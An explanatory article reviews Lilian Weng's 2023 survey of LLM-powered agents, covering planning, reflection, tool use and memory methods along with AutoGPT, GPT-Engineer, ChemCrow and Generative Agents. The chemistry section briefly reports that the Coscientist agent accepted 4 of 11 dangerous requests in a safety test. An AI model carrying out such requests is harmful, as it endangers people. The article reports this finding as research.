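# Lilian Weng's "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents" (2023) and its account of what an AI agent is made of

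## What does the 2023 post say an LLM agent is?

*LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* is a survey article that Lilian Weng, a machine learning researcher then at OpenAI, published on her blog, Lil'Log, on 23 June 2023. It covers software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, works towards a goal over many steps, deciding what to do next and acting through other programs. Weng described such a system as a model supported by planning, memory and tool use, and sorted recent papers and demonstration projects under those headings. All the results in the post come from other people's work.

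Weng worked at OpenAI from February 2018 to November 2024, and her posts there included head of applied AI research and vice president for safety research, according to The Org's career profile *Lilian Weng*. She then co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and left it in late July 2026. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that within days OpenAI confirmed she would return to the company to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones.

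### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given some text, called the prompt, it produces a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), then another, and so on. By itself it does nothing more. Grootendorst points out in *A Visual Guide to LLM Agents* that a bare LLM does not even remember a conversation. A chatbot appears to remember because the program around the model sends the earlier messages with each new one. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so a long enough conversation will not fit.

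Developers can change what a model does by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This alters its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. They can also use prompting, which Weng defined in a separate post on prompt engineering as steering a model's behaviour without updating its weights. With in-context learning, the model follows examples in the prompt. For instance, it might see three addresses rewritten in a certain format and rewrite a fourth the same way. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window.

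An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to request something from another. An agent program typically uses one API to reach the model and others to reach a search engine or a weather service.

### The demos of spring 2023

Weng opened by naming AutoGPT, GPT-Engineer and BabyAGI as inspiring examples. AutoGPT and BabyAGI had appeared that spring, along with many similar projects. Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, had counted thirteen by 19 April, and credited AutoGPT to Toran Bruce Richards and BabyAGI to Yohei Nakajima. Weng's post covers seven of the thirteen, so much of her material was already in circulation, and her contribution was to organize it. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 April, less than a month after its launch, when BabyAGI had about 12,000, by the count of the investment firm Sequoia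 Capital. Stars are bookmarks, so these counts reflect enormous public interest but don't measure whether the software worked.

BabyAGI is the easiest to follow. Konwinski reproduced its documentation, which describes an infinite loop around a task list. The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to OpenAI's model with the overall objective. It stores the answer in Pinecone, a searchable database, then creates new tasks based on that answer, reorders the list and starts again. The model answers each task in text, and the description includes no way for it to search the web or run code. A user who gave BabyAGI the objective of planning a conference would get a growing list of tasks and written answers. Weng mentioned the project once and did not explain how it works, but it has two of her three components, planning and memory, and almost none of the third, tool use.

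### The framework

In Weng's scheme, the LLM "functions as the agent's brain", meaning that it makes the decisions, while ordinary software carries them out and returns the results.

Planning consists of decomposition, in which the agent breaks a large task into smaller, manageable subgoals, and reflection, in which it criticises its past actions, learns from its mistakes and refines later steps.

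Memory has two parts as well. Weng counted all in-context learning as short-term memory, which therefore includes whatever is in the context window. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, often in a vector store (a database that software can search for entries related to a query), and the agent retrieves what it needs. She wrote that this memory could hold "(infinite)" information over extended periods.

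Tool use means calling external APIs for what the model's weights do not contain. Weng's examples are current information, code execution, and access to proprietary sources. This definition is rather narrow because it treats a tool mainly as a source of missing information, while some of the tools in her own examples exist to change something, such as those AutoGPT could use to send a tweet or delete a file.

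The diagram at the top of the post places the agent among four elements: planning, memory, tools and action. Weng gave each of the first three a long section, headed "Component One" and so on, but gave action none. Wang (2023), in *Lecture 9*, a university lecture from that winter, presented "four elements" and added a definition of action that is not in the post: the ability to execute actions in the real or virtual world, from digital tasks to the control of robots, relying on planning, memory and tool use. If action relies on the other three, it is better understood as what the whole system produces than as a fourth part of it.

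The list of components also omits repetition, which nearly every system in the post depends on. The programmer Simon Willison includes it in his definition of an agent as an LLM that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve goals. He adds that this setup provides a basic memory, because the earlier steps remain in the conversation. His description of a procedure is compatible with Weng's list of parts, but a reader who has only the list might picture planning and memory as separate modules, each with its own code, which is far from true of AutoGPT.

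### AutoGPT's prompt, part by part

Weng reprinted AutoGPT's system message, the standing instructions that the program gives the model before anything else. It opens with a user-supplied name and description for the agent, and a rule that the agent must always make decisions independently, without asking the user for help. It then lists the user's goals, five numbered constraints, 20 numbered commands, four resources, four rules on self-evaluation, and a format for replies. Each reply must be in JSON, a structured data format that programs can read. It has a "thoughts" part, with fields for the main thought, the reasoning, a plan, a criticism and a summary to speak to the user, and a "command" part with one command name and its arguments.

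The model plans by filling in a field in every reply with a short bulleted plan for reaching the goals the user supplies. No separate planner checks the plan or makes the model follow it.

The next field, "criticism", is for reflection. Three of the four evaluation rules support it by requiring the model to review its actions, criticise its broader behaviour and reflect on past decisions. (The fourth is that every command has a cost.) The order of the fields matters because an LLM writes from beginning to end. If it follows the format, it writes the criticism after the plan and before the command, so the criticism can affect what the agent does next but cannot repair the plan until the following reply. The model also has to write the criticism before the command in that reply has produced a result.

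The prompt covers memory mostly through warnings. The first constraint is that short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately. The model announced in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), by comparison, accepts up to a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. The second constraint is that thinking about similar events will help the model recall past ones. This makes sense only if the surrounding program searches stored records for anything resembling the recent text and adds what it finds to the prompt. That is presumably the meaning of "Long Term memory management", which is listed among the resources. None of the 20 commands searches such a store directly.

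Most of the commands are tools in Weng's sense, but several do double duty:

| Commands | Number | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Search Google, browse a website | 2 | Tool use, to obtain information |
| Write, read, append to, delete and search files | 5 | Tool use, and also long-term memory |
| Start, message, list and delete helper agents | 4 | Tool use, in the service of decomposition |
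| Clone a code repository; analyse, improve, test and run code | 5 | Tool use |
| Generate an image, send a tweet | 2 | Tool use, to make or publish something |
| Do nothing, declare the task complete | 2 | None: these steer the loop |

The helper agents, recommended in the prompt for simple tasks, run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. So when the main agent splits off a subtask and delegates it, it is using a tool call to plan.

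All of this is only text until another program acts on it. AutoGPT's documentation, which Wang quotes, describes the design as letting an LLM decide what to do "over and over" while its results go back into the prompt. Suppose a user wants a comparison of three bicycle lights, saved as a file. The model's first reply might contain a plan to search, read some reviews and write up the findings, followed by the Google command and a search phrase. The surrounding program must then:

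1. parse the reply as JSON, and repair it or ask again if that fails;
2. check that the command is one of the 20 and has the arguments it needs;
3. run the search;
4. add the results to the conversation, leaving out older material if the total no longer fits;
5. send everything back to the model for its next reply.

The cycle continues until the model issues the "task complete" command or somebody stops the program. The first step caused a lot of trouble because one stray comma, or a sentence before the opening bracket, is enough to make a standard JSON parser reject the whole reply. The prompt ends with an instruction to produce output that Python's parser can read, but Weng observed that a lot of AutoGPT's code still deals with parsing formats. She called the project a "cool proof-of-concept demo" with quite a lot of reliability issues, and gave no figures for how often it finished a task.

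### GPT-Engineer

GPT-Engineer, by contrast, assumes the user is available to answer questions. It is meant to turn a written description into a whole repository of code, but its first system message tells the model not to carry out the instructions it reads. Instead, the model should list in short bullets what is unclear, pick one question and wait for the answer.

In the sample Weng reprinted, the user asks for a Super Mario game in Python, with keyboard control and separate files for the game's data, display and input handling. The model finds three unclear areas and asks about levels, characters and rules. The user describes ten levels and a plumber who walks and jumps. The model then asks how to divide the files, and the user tells it to make its own assumptions and state them.

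The program then switches to a second system message, for writing code. The model must name the core classes and functions, with a comment on the purpose of each, and then write out every file in full, starting with the one that starts the program, then the files it imports. Each file must include its filename in a fixed layout so that software can split the answer into separate files. In the sample, the model's reply lists its assumptions as requested but still ends with a question about whether the user would like anything about the keyboard clarified, and the next message repeats the coding instructions almost in full.

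Weng's components fit GPT-Engineer unevenly. The list of classes and functions is decomposition, and the conversation is short-term memory. Reflection amounts to an instruction to double-check that all parts of the architecture are present before finishing. Tool use is nearly absent. In the workflow Weng presented, the model calls no outside software, and nobody runs the code and returns the error messages, so the model has no results to learn from. GPT-Engineer would hardly count as an agent by Willison's definition. AutoGPT did get feedback, but it was forbidden to consult its user, so it could spend many steps on a misreading that one question would have cleared up.

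AutoGPT's developers later turned it into a platform where people assemble agents from ready-made blocks. Anton Osika, who created GPT-Engineer, later co-founded Lovable, whose product builds web applications from written descriptions.

Weng ended the post with three weaknesses she had begun to notice across the papers and demos: the context window is too small for the history and instructions an agent needs, LLMs plan poorly over long tasks and struggle to adjust to unexpected errors, and natural language is an unreliable interface between a model and other software. These are a practitioner's impressions, given without measurements. The third has the most support in the post, since anyone could read the demos' code and see how much of it parsed the model's replies.

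## How do the planning, reflection and tool-use methods work?

AutoGPT plans by filling in one field of its reply. Most of the research Weng gathered describes more deliberate methods, and she began with ways to break a task into steps.

### Breaking a task into steps

Chain of thought is the simplest of these methods. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt, each showing the steps from a question to its answer. The model then wrote out its own steps for a new question. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. The instruction to "think step by step", which Weng used to describe the technique, belongs to a later variant that needs no examples, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats it separately. Both versions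 assume a capable enough model, since the gains appeared in large ones, and a sound first line of reasoning, since neither makes the model go back over its earlier steps.

That second assumption fails badly on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, found that GPT-4 with chain of thought solved 4% of 100 fairly hard puzzles. About 60% of its attempts were already beyond rescue after the first equation. Their alternative is a search through a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 it goes like this:

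1. The model proposes several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. A second prompt asks the model whether each set of remaining numbers can reach 24: sure, maybe or impossible. The program asks three times per candidate.
3. The program keeps the five best candidates and drops the rest.
4. The model extends the survivors in the same way, perhaps with 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24.

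This is breadth-first search. It solved 74% of the puzzles, or 45% when the program kept only one candidate per step. Sampling 100 separate chains of thought per puzzle, and counting the puzzle as solved if any chain was right, gave 49%. The search takes many model calls, however. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated about 70 nodes per puzzle and four calls per node, or roughly 280 calls. The crossword experiments used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until the model judges it hopeless, then backs up.

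Tree of Thoughts depends on the model being able to judge a half-finished solution and freely return to an earlier step. A model solving a puzzle can backtrack this way, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a tweet can't return to the state before it acted, so the method is better suited to planning actions than to carrying them out.

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a program called a classical planner does the planning instead of the model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a stack of five blocks to rearrange, and its fourth move broke the rules by placing a block on top of one that was already covered. A classical planner does not make this kind of mistake, but it needs the problem in a formal language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). PDDL uses two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it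 makes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model translates the user's description into a problem file, the planner searches for a plan, and the model translates the plan back into English.

On the block problems, this produced the shortest possible plan 90% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4 alone and 0% for Tree of Thoughts under the same time limit. It solved no problems in a floor-painting domain. It also solved none in any domain when Liu and colleagues left out a sample problem file, because the translation depends on having one to copy. They assume that the system knows when to call the planner, that somebody supplies the sample, and that a human expert has already written the domain file. The last assumption is the hardest to meet because, as Weng noted, domain files are common in some robotics work but rare elsewhere. It is hard to imagine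 one for comparing bicycle lights. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some can help complete domain files, which loosens the requirement a little.

### ReAct

All three methods settle on an answer or a plan before taking any action. In *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), by contrast, the model thinks between actions. ReAct expands the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. Anything the agent picks from L is a thought, which changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. The thought joins the context, where the model can read it when choosing the next action. The model learns the format from a few trajectories in its prompt, each a record of the thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt.

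The attempt below is shortened from one in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023). The agent used ReAct, and its task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need a mug, then a lamp. I'll check the drawers first. | Go to drawer 1 | It is closed. |
| (after searching the drawers) | Go to desk 1 | A desk lamp, a mug, a laptop and some small items |
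| That's a mug. I should take it. | Take the mug | You pick it up. |
| Now I need a lamp. I'll start with desk 1. | Go to desk 1 | Nothing happens. |
| | Go to desk 2 | An alarm clock, a bowl, another mug, two pencils |
| I've found a lamp. | Use the lamp | Nothing happens. |
| | Use the lamp | Nothing happens. |

The context still included the observation that the lamp was next to the first mug, but the model walked away and tried to use a lamp where there was none. The trace at least makes the mistake easy to find.

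Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM 540B on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and on ALFWorld.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | ALFWorld, tasks completed (best of six prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone (chain of thought) | 29.4% | Not tested |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 45% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 71% |
| ReAct, falling back on a vote among chains of thought | 35.1% | Not tested |

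Weng reported that ReAct beat acting alone, and it did on both tests. She left out that on HotpotQA it lost to chain of thought, which reasons without access to Wikipedia. A hand check of sampled trajectories suggests why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's, but reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of chain of thought's. Some of ReAct's errors came from repeating the same thought and action in a loop. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately crude and gave only the first five sentences of an article, so ReAct might have won with a better one. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct beat chain of thought by 60.9% to 56.3%.

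The ALFWorld gain is much larger, but its cause is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task being tested, and finds that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains it. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupted the results. The original prompts did use examples from the same type of household task, so the objection seems serious. It weakens the claim that writing thoughts makes the agent plan well, though the format is still useful for running an agent.

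### Reflexion

A ReAct agent that fails the mug task would start its next attempt with no record of the last one. Reflexion gives it notes. In the version Weng described, the procedure is:

1. After every action, a rule decides whether to stop. It returns 1 (stop and reflect) if the agent has repeated an action and received the same observation more than a set number of times, or if it has taken more than a set number of actions. Otherwise it returns 0.
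2. When the agent stops without success, an LLM reads the failed trajectory, the fact of failure and any earlier notes. It also sees two examples of failed trajectories paired with good reflections. It then writes a reflection on what went wrong.
3. The program stores the reflection, resets the environment and starts again with up to three reflections in the prompt.

The run ends when the agent succeeds, runs out of trials or stops improving. In ALFWorld, the limit was 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues used "hallucination", which normally means making things up, to mean two or more identical actions with identical results.

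After the failure with the mug, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and then turned on the lamp, which is the order it had just criticised. Its diagnosis was therefore wrong, and it benefited instead from remembering where the lamp was.

Reflexion solved 97% of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials, compared with 75% for ReAct agents that retried without notes. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion reached 54% after seven trials (51% in the abstract), while plain ReAct stayed at 34% despite retrying. This difference looks like strong evidence that the notes help, though ReAct may have failed to improve partly because its retries hardly varied.

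Later versions of Reflexion kept the loop and broadened it. The NeurIPS version (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) adds Shunyu Yao, ReAct's lead author, as a co-author and separates the agent into an actor, an evaluator and a reflection model. The fixed stopping rule becomes one of several possible evaluators. For programming, the evaluator is a set of tests that the model writes itself, and the agent keeps only one reflection. This raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on another set, MBPP, where wrong programs passed the model's own tests far more often. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving or writing useful reflections. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the method, combining it with ReAct and keeping the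 limit of three reflections.

Weng also filed Chain of Hindsight and Algorithm Distillation under self-reflection. Unlike ReAct's prompting and Reflexion, both methods train the model and so change its weights. Chain of Hindsight fine-tunes it on series of answers ranked from worse to better, with human feedback attached. Algorithm Distillation trains it on the recorded progress of reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) so that it continues their improvement.

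### Does reflection help without outside feedback?

In every Reflexion success, the agent received an external signal that it had failed. ALFWorld reports whether the task is done. On HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one and allowed another try only if it was wrong, so the score could not fall. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the correct answers aren't available when a model is doing real work. When they asked models to review their answers without this help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense, often because it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

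Reflexion's own programming experiments also suggest that the model could use an error report but could not reliably produce one. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. The differences from the 60% baseline are only four problems each, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

Reasoning models, which train on long chains of thought, often recheck their work unprompted, but the checks they make after a first answer rarely correct it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of these models on five sets of maths problems. It counted everything a model wrote after its first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections used between 17%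 and 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The definition excludes checking before the first answer, so it probably understates how much these models correct themselves.

Models struggle to correct themselves partly because they don't notice their errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models miss mistakes in their own output that they correct when the same mistakes are presented as someone else's. Forcing the models to continue with a word like "But" or "However" led them to make some of the corrections they had missed, so they already had the ability to make them. Earlier work summarised in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) also identifies finding errors, rather than fixing them, as the main difficulty.

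Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about how general the failure is. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same questions and then a chance to revise their answers. On multiple-choice maths, people improved from 83% to 88% on average, while the five main models changed by less than two percentage points. Every model got worse at guessing the rating that went with a film review. They measure the gain in bits, as log₂ of the probability of the correct answer after revision minus log₂ of the probability before, so a rise from 50% to 75% would be a gain of about 0.58 bits. On the maths questions the models' gain was close to zero, much as if they had answered afresh. Most of the models date from 2024, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

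Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models revise their answers on tasks where revision was more likely to help. One task was satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on this task on average, and raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65%. Gains on other tasks were smaller, especially for the strongest model, and a few scores fell. Within one reasoning benchmark, revision helped more on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify.

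Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer without external information. The satisfiability results fit poorly with that as a general rule, because the formula already determines whether an answer works. The model had all the information it needed but had not yet done the calculation. Stav and colleagues did not test whether revision beats using the same computation another way. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among nine answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, against 83.0% for nine answers produced by models debating each other. Reflection probably works best for an agent when it can check its answer against something, such as a test result or an error message.

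### Choosing and calling tools

Tools supply many of those checks, but the model has to call them properly. MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language) uses an LLM as a router that sends each request to an expert module, which might be another neural network, a calculator or a weather service. In its arithmetic experiment, the model had more trouble with word problems than with explicitly stated arithmetic, because it often failed to extract the right numbers to pass to the calculator.

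Toolformer trains a model to make tool calls itself. The model inserts possible calls into ordinary text, and is then fine-tuned on that text with only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. This teaches it when to use a tool without people labelling each case.

HuggingGPT uses ChatGPT to coordinate other AI models from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Suppose a user uploads a photo and asks for a spoken description:

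1. **Task planning.** ChatGPT divides the request into tasks, each with a type, an ID, its inputs and the tasks it depends on. Here, speech generation depends on image captioning.
2. **Model selection.** For each task, ChatGPT picks from a list of models as if answering a multiple-choice question. The program first filters the list by task type, since the full catalogue would not fit in the context window.
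3. **Task execution.** The chosen models run, and the program records their results.
4. **Response generation.** ChatGPT answers the user and explains what it did, including where to find any files.

Weng listed slow repeated model calls, the need for a long context window and unstable outputs as obstacles to practical use. A mistake in the first stage also carries into the later ones, and none of the four stages sends the work back for replanning.

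API-Bank tests such abilities separately, with 53 tools and 264 annotated dialogues containing 568 tool calls. At level 1, the model has a tool's description and must decide whether to call it, call it correctly and respond to the result. At level 2, it must search for a suitable tool and read its documentation. At level 3, it must plan several calls to meet a vague request, such as booking a trip. The levels help to locate a failure, because an agent may format its calls correctly but be unable to choose the right one.

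### Two chemistry agents

ChemCrow, by Bran and colleagues, combines these methods for organic synthesis, drug discovery and materials design. The model receives the name, purpose and input format of each tool and follows ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation. ChemCrow had 13 tools in the 2023 preprint that Weng used and 18 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

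An LLM judge rated ChemCrow and GPT-4 without the tools as nearly equal, but human chemists, who assessed whether the answers were complete and chemically correct, preferred ChemCrow by a large margin. Weng suggested that a model without deep expertise may not recognise its own flaws. The same problem affects self-correction, and here it would also have led a developer who relied on the LLM judge to conclude that the tools were barely worth having.

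Boiko and colleagues built an agent to design, plan and carry out experiments. It could browse the internet, read documentation, run code, call other LLMs and control laboratory robots through their APIs. The journal version, published in *Nature* in December 2023, calls the system Coscientist and reports that it planned and ran real chemical reactions. In the preprint's safety test, the agent accepted 4 of 11 dangerous requests. The model's own refusals were therefore not a sufficient safeguard, though we can't tell from that figure alone whether having tools made the model more compliant.

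## How does an agent remember more than its context window holds?

Whatever an agent learns while working must either stay in the context window or be stored outside the model. Weng covered this under memory, the second of her components, and started with psychology.

### The comparison with human memory

Weng matched three kinds of human memory with parts of an agent. Sensory memory, which holds an impression for up to a few seconds after a sight or sound ends, corresponds to learned embeddings of raw inputs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text or an image, so that related inputs get similar lists. Short-term memory, which holds about seven items for 20 to 30 seconds, corresponds to in-context learning. Long-term memory, which can last for decades, corresponds to an external vector store, which holds embeddings.

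Weng called her mapping of human memory onto agent components rough. The comparison is closest for short-term memory, since a context window is also limited and temporary, though its text stays word for word until the surrounding program removes it. The comparison is weaker for sensory memory, which is a very brief store, while an embedding is a format, and a vector store keeps embeddings indefinitely.

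The biggest gap in Weng's mapping of human memory onto agents is skills. She divided human long-term memory into explicit memory, for facts and events, and procedural memory, for skills like riding a bike. A vector store covers only explicit memory. The obvious counterpart to procedural memory is the model's weights, which hold its ability to write Python, but the mapping leaves them out. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes them, distinguishing readable text from memory in a model's internal activations or trained parameters. The survey also treats the reuse of procedures as a separate topic.

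### Searching by inner product

To save a memory, the program computes its embedding and stores it with the text. To recall something, it embeds the current question, called the query, and looks for the stored vectors that match it best. One measure of a match is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Large-Scale Inference with Anisotropic Vector Quantization*, define maximum inner product search (MIPS) as finding

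x* = argmax q · x, over all x in X,

where q is the query and X is the set of stored vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let q = (1, 0).

| Memory | Vector | Inner product with q | Length | Inner product after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| b | (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| c | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

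MIPS picks b because b is long, even though it points 45 degrees away from the query. If the program first divides each vector by its length, a scores highest and b scores lowest. When the query also has length 1, this score is the cosine similarity. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, note that MIPS is mostly for recommendation systems, and that it is equivalent to finding the vector nearest the query when all the stored vectors have the same length. An agent searching its notes usually needs the closest meaning, so cosine similarity is more natural.

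### Approximate search

An exact search compares the query with every stored memory. For a million memories, each stored as a vector of 768 numbers, that means 768 million multiplications per query. Approximate methods search only a small part of the store and sometimes miss the best match. According to Douze and colleagues, they become worthwhile at around 10,000 vectors. An agent that saved 100 notes a day would take more than three months to reach that number, so these methods matter mainly for agents that search large document collections.

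Weng described five of them and opened the memory section by thanking ChatGPT for helping her draft it. The original papers support her general account but not every detail.

HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), from Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, arranges the vectors in layers of linked points. Every vector is on the bottom layer. A random draw decides how much higher each one also goes, so each layer has far fewer points than the one below, with longer links between them. A search goes like this:

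1. Start at a fixed entry point on the top layer.
2. Compare the query with that point's neighbours and move to the closest. Repeat until no neighbour is closer to the query.
3. Drop to the next layer and continue from the same point.
4. On the bottom layer, keep a list of the best points found so far, and explore the neighbours of the closest unexplored one. Stop when that point is further from the query than the worst entry on the list.
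5. Return the best entries.

A longer list makes the search slower and more accurate. Weng incorrectly wrote that HNSW starts from a random node. Its predecessor, NSW, uses random starting points, and Malkov and Yashunin list the explicit choice of an entry point among HNSW's main contributions.

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) assigns vectors to buckets so that similar ones probably land together, then searches only the query's bucket. Ordinary LSH doesn't work for MIPS. A query always lands in the same bucket as a stored vector identical to it, but its best match may be in another bucket. In the example above, a's inner product is 0.82 with itself and 3 with b. *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) proved that no ordinary LSH scheme can solve MIPS, and solved it by transforming queries and stored vectors differently. Weng's description works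 for vectors of equal length.

A more serious problem is her claim that FAISS assumes distances in high-dimensional space follow a Gaussian distribution, and that clusters should therefore exist. The clustering that Douze and colleagues describe doesn't need this assumption, and the inference is doubtful, since random data with no clusters can produce roughly Gaussian distances. FAISS is a library with about a dozen index types, including HNSW. Weng described one type, which groups the vectors into K clusters and searches only the P clusters nearest the query. With N vectors in equal clusters, this takes K + P × N/K comparisons. For a million vectors in 1,000 clusters, searching 10 clusters takes 11,000 comparisons.

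FAISS and Google's ScaNN library also use quantization, which saves space and time by replacing each vector with an approximation from a small codebook. ScaNN introduced a new way to choose the approximation. Suppose the program stores (1, 0) as either (0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1). Both are off by 0.1, but for the query (1, 0) the first changes the inner product from 1 to 0.9 and the second leaves it at 1. Guo and colleagues therefore penalise errors along the vector's own direction more than errors at right angles to it, an idea Weng describes correctly.

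### Generative Agents

The post's most detailed example of memory doesn't need any of these techniques. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 characters in a small simulated town and used GPT-3.5 to decide what each one did and said. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job and relationships, which the program splits into the character's first memories. The program then records everything the character perceives in a memory stream, a list of short sentences stored with the times they were created and last accessed.

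When a character has to act, the program scores every memory in its stream on three measures:

- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Retrieving a memory therefore refreshes it, which Weng's summary ("recent events have higher scores") misses.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is created. Tidying a room gets 2 and asking someone on a date gets 8.
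- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1, then adds them with equal weights. The top memories that fit go into the prompt. With invented numbers, suppose the café owner Isabella is asked about her plans for Valentine's Day and has three memories:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Cosine similarity | Rescaled scores | Total |
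|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Maria is studying chemistry | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.86 + 0.2 + 0.29 | 1.35 |
| Maria and I discussed a party | 24 | 7 | 0.8 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |

The party ranks first even though it is the oldest memory. However, rescaling exaggerates small differences. The raw recency values here range only from 0.89 to 0.995, but rescaling spreads them as widely as the other two measures.

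Reflection in this system summarises experience, whereas Reflexion's stored notes diagnose failures. It starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three broad questions. The program retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite them. The conclusions go back into the stream, where later reflections can build on them. When a student called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named the neighbour he passed most often if he had no reflections to draw on, but with them he named Maria, who shared his interest in research.

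Plans also go into the memory stream. Without a plan, the agent Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00. To make a plan, the model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The judges could watch a replay of each character's life and read its memories. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players.

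| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. This is good evidence that access to the memory stream made the characters more believable, and that reflections and plans helped further. But the experiment never removed recency, importance or relevance separately, so it doesn't show whether all three are needed. The crowdworkers were also an easy standard to beat, as Park and colleagues did not intend them to represent expert performance.

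The researchers also ran the town for two game days to see whether news would spread. At the start, only Sam knew about his run for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her Valentine's party. By the end, 8 of the 25 characters knew about Sam and 13 knew about the party, and the researchers found the conversation behind each claim in the character's memory. Five of the twelve who had heard about the party from others came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The simulation cost thousands of dollars.

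Retrieval often caused the mistakes. A character called Tom said he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his memory of needing to have that discussion, but not his memory that there was a party. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, still teaches the design.

### Is the context window still too small?

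With both memories in its context, the model would probably have given a sensible answer. Weng makes the general point under finite context, the first weakness she lists for these agents. She says a vector store gives access to more knowledge but is less powerful than attention over the full text, where the model can relate any part to any other.

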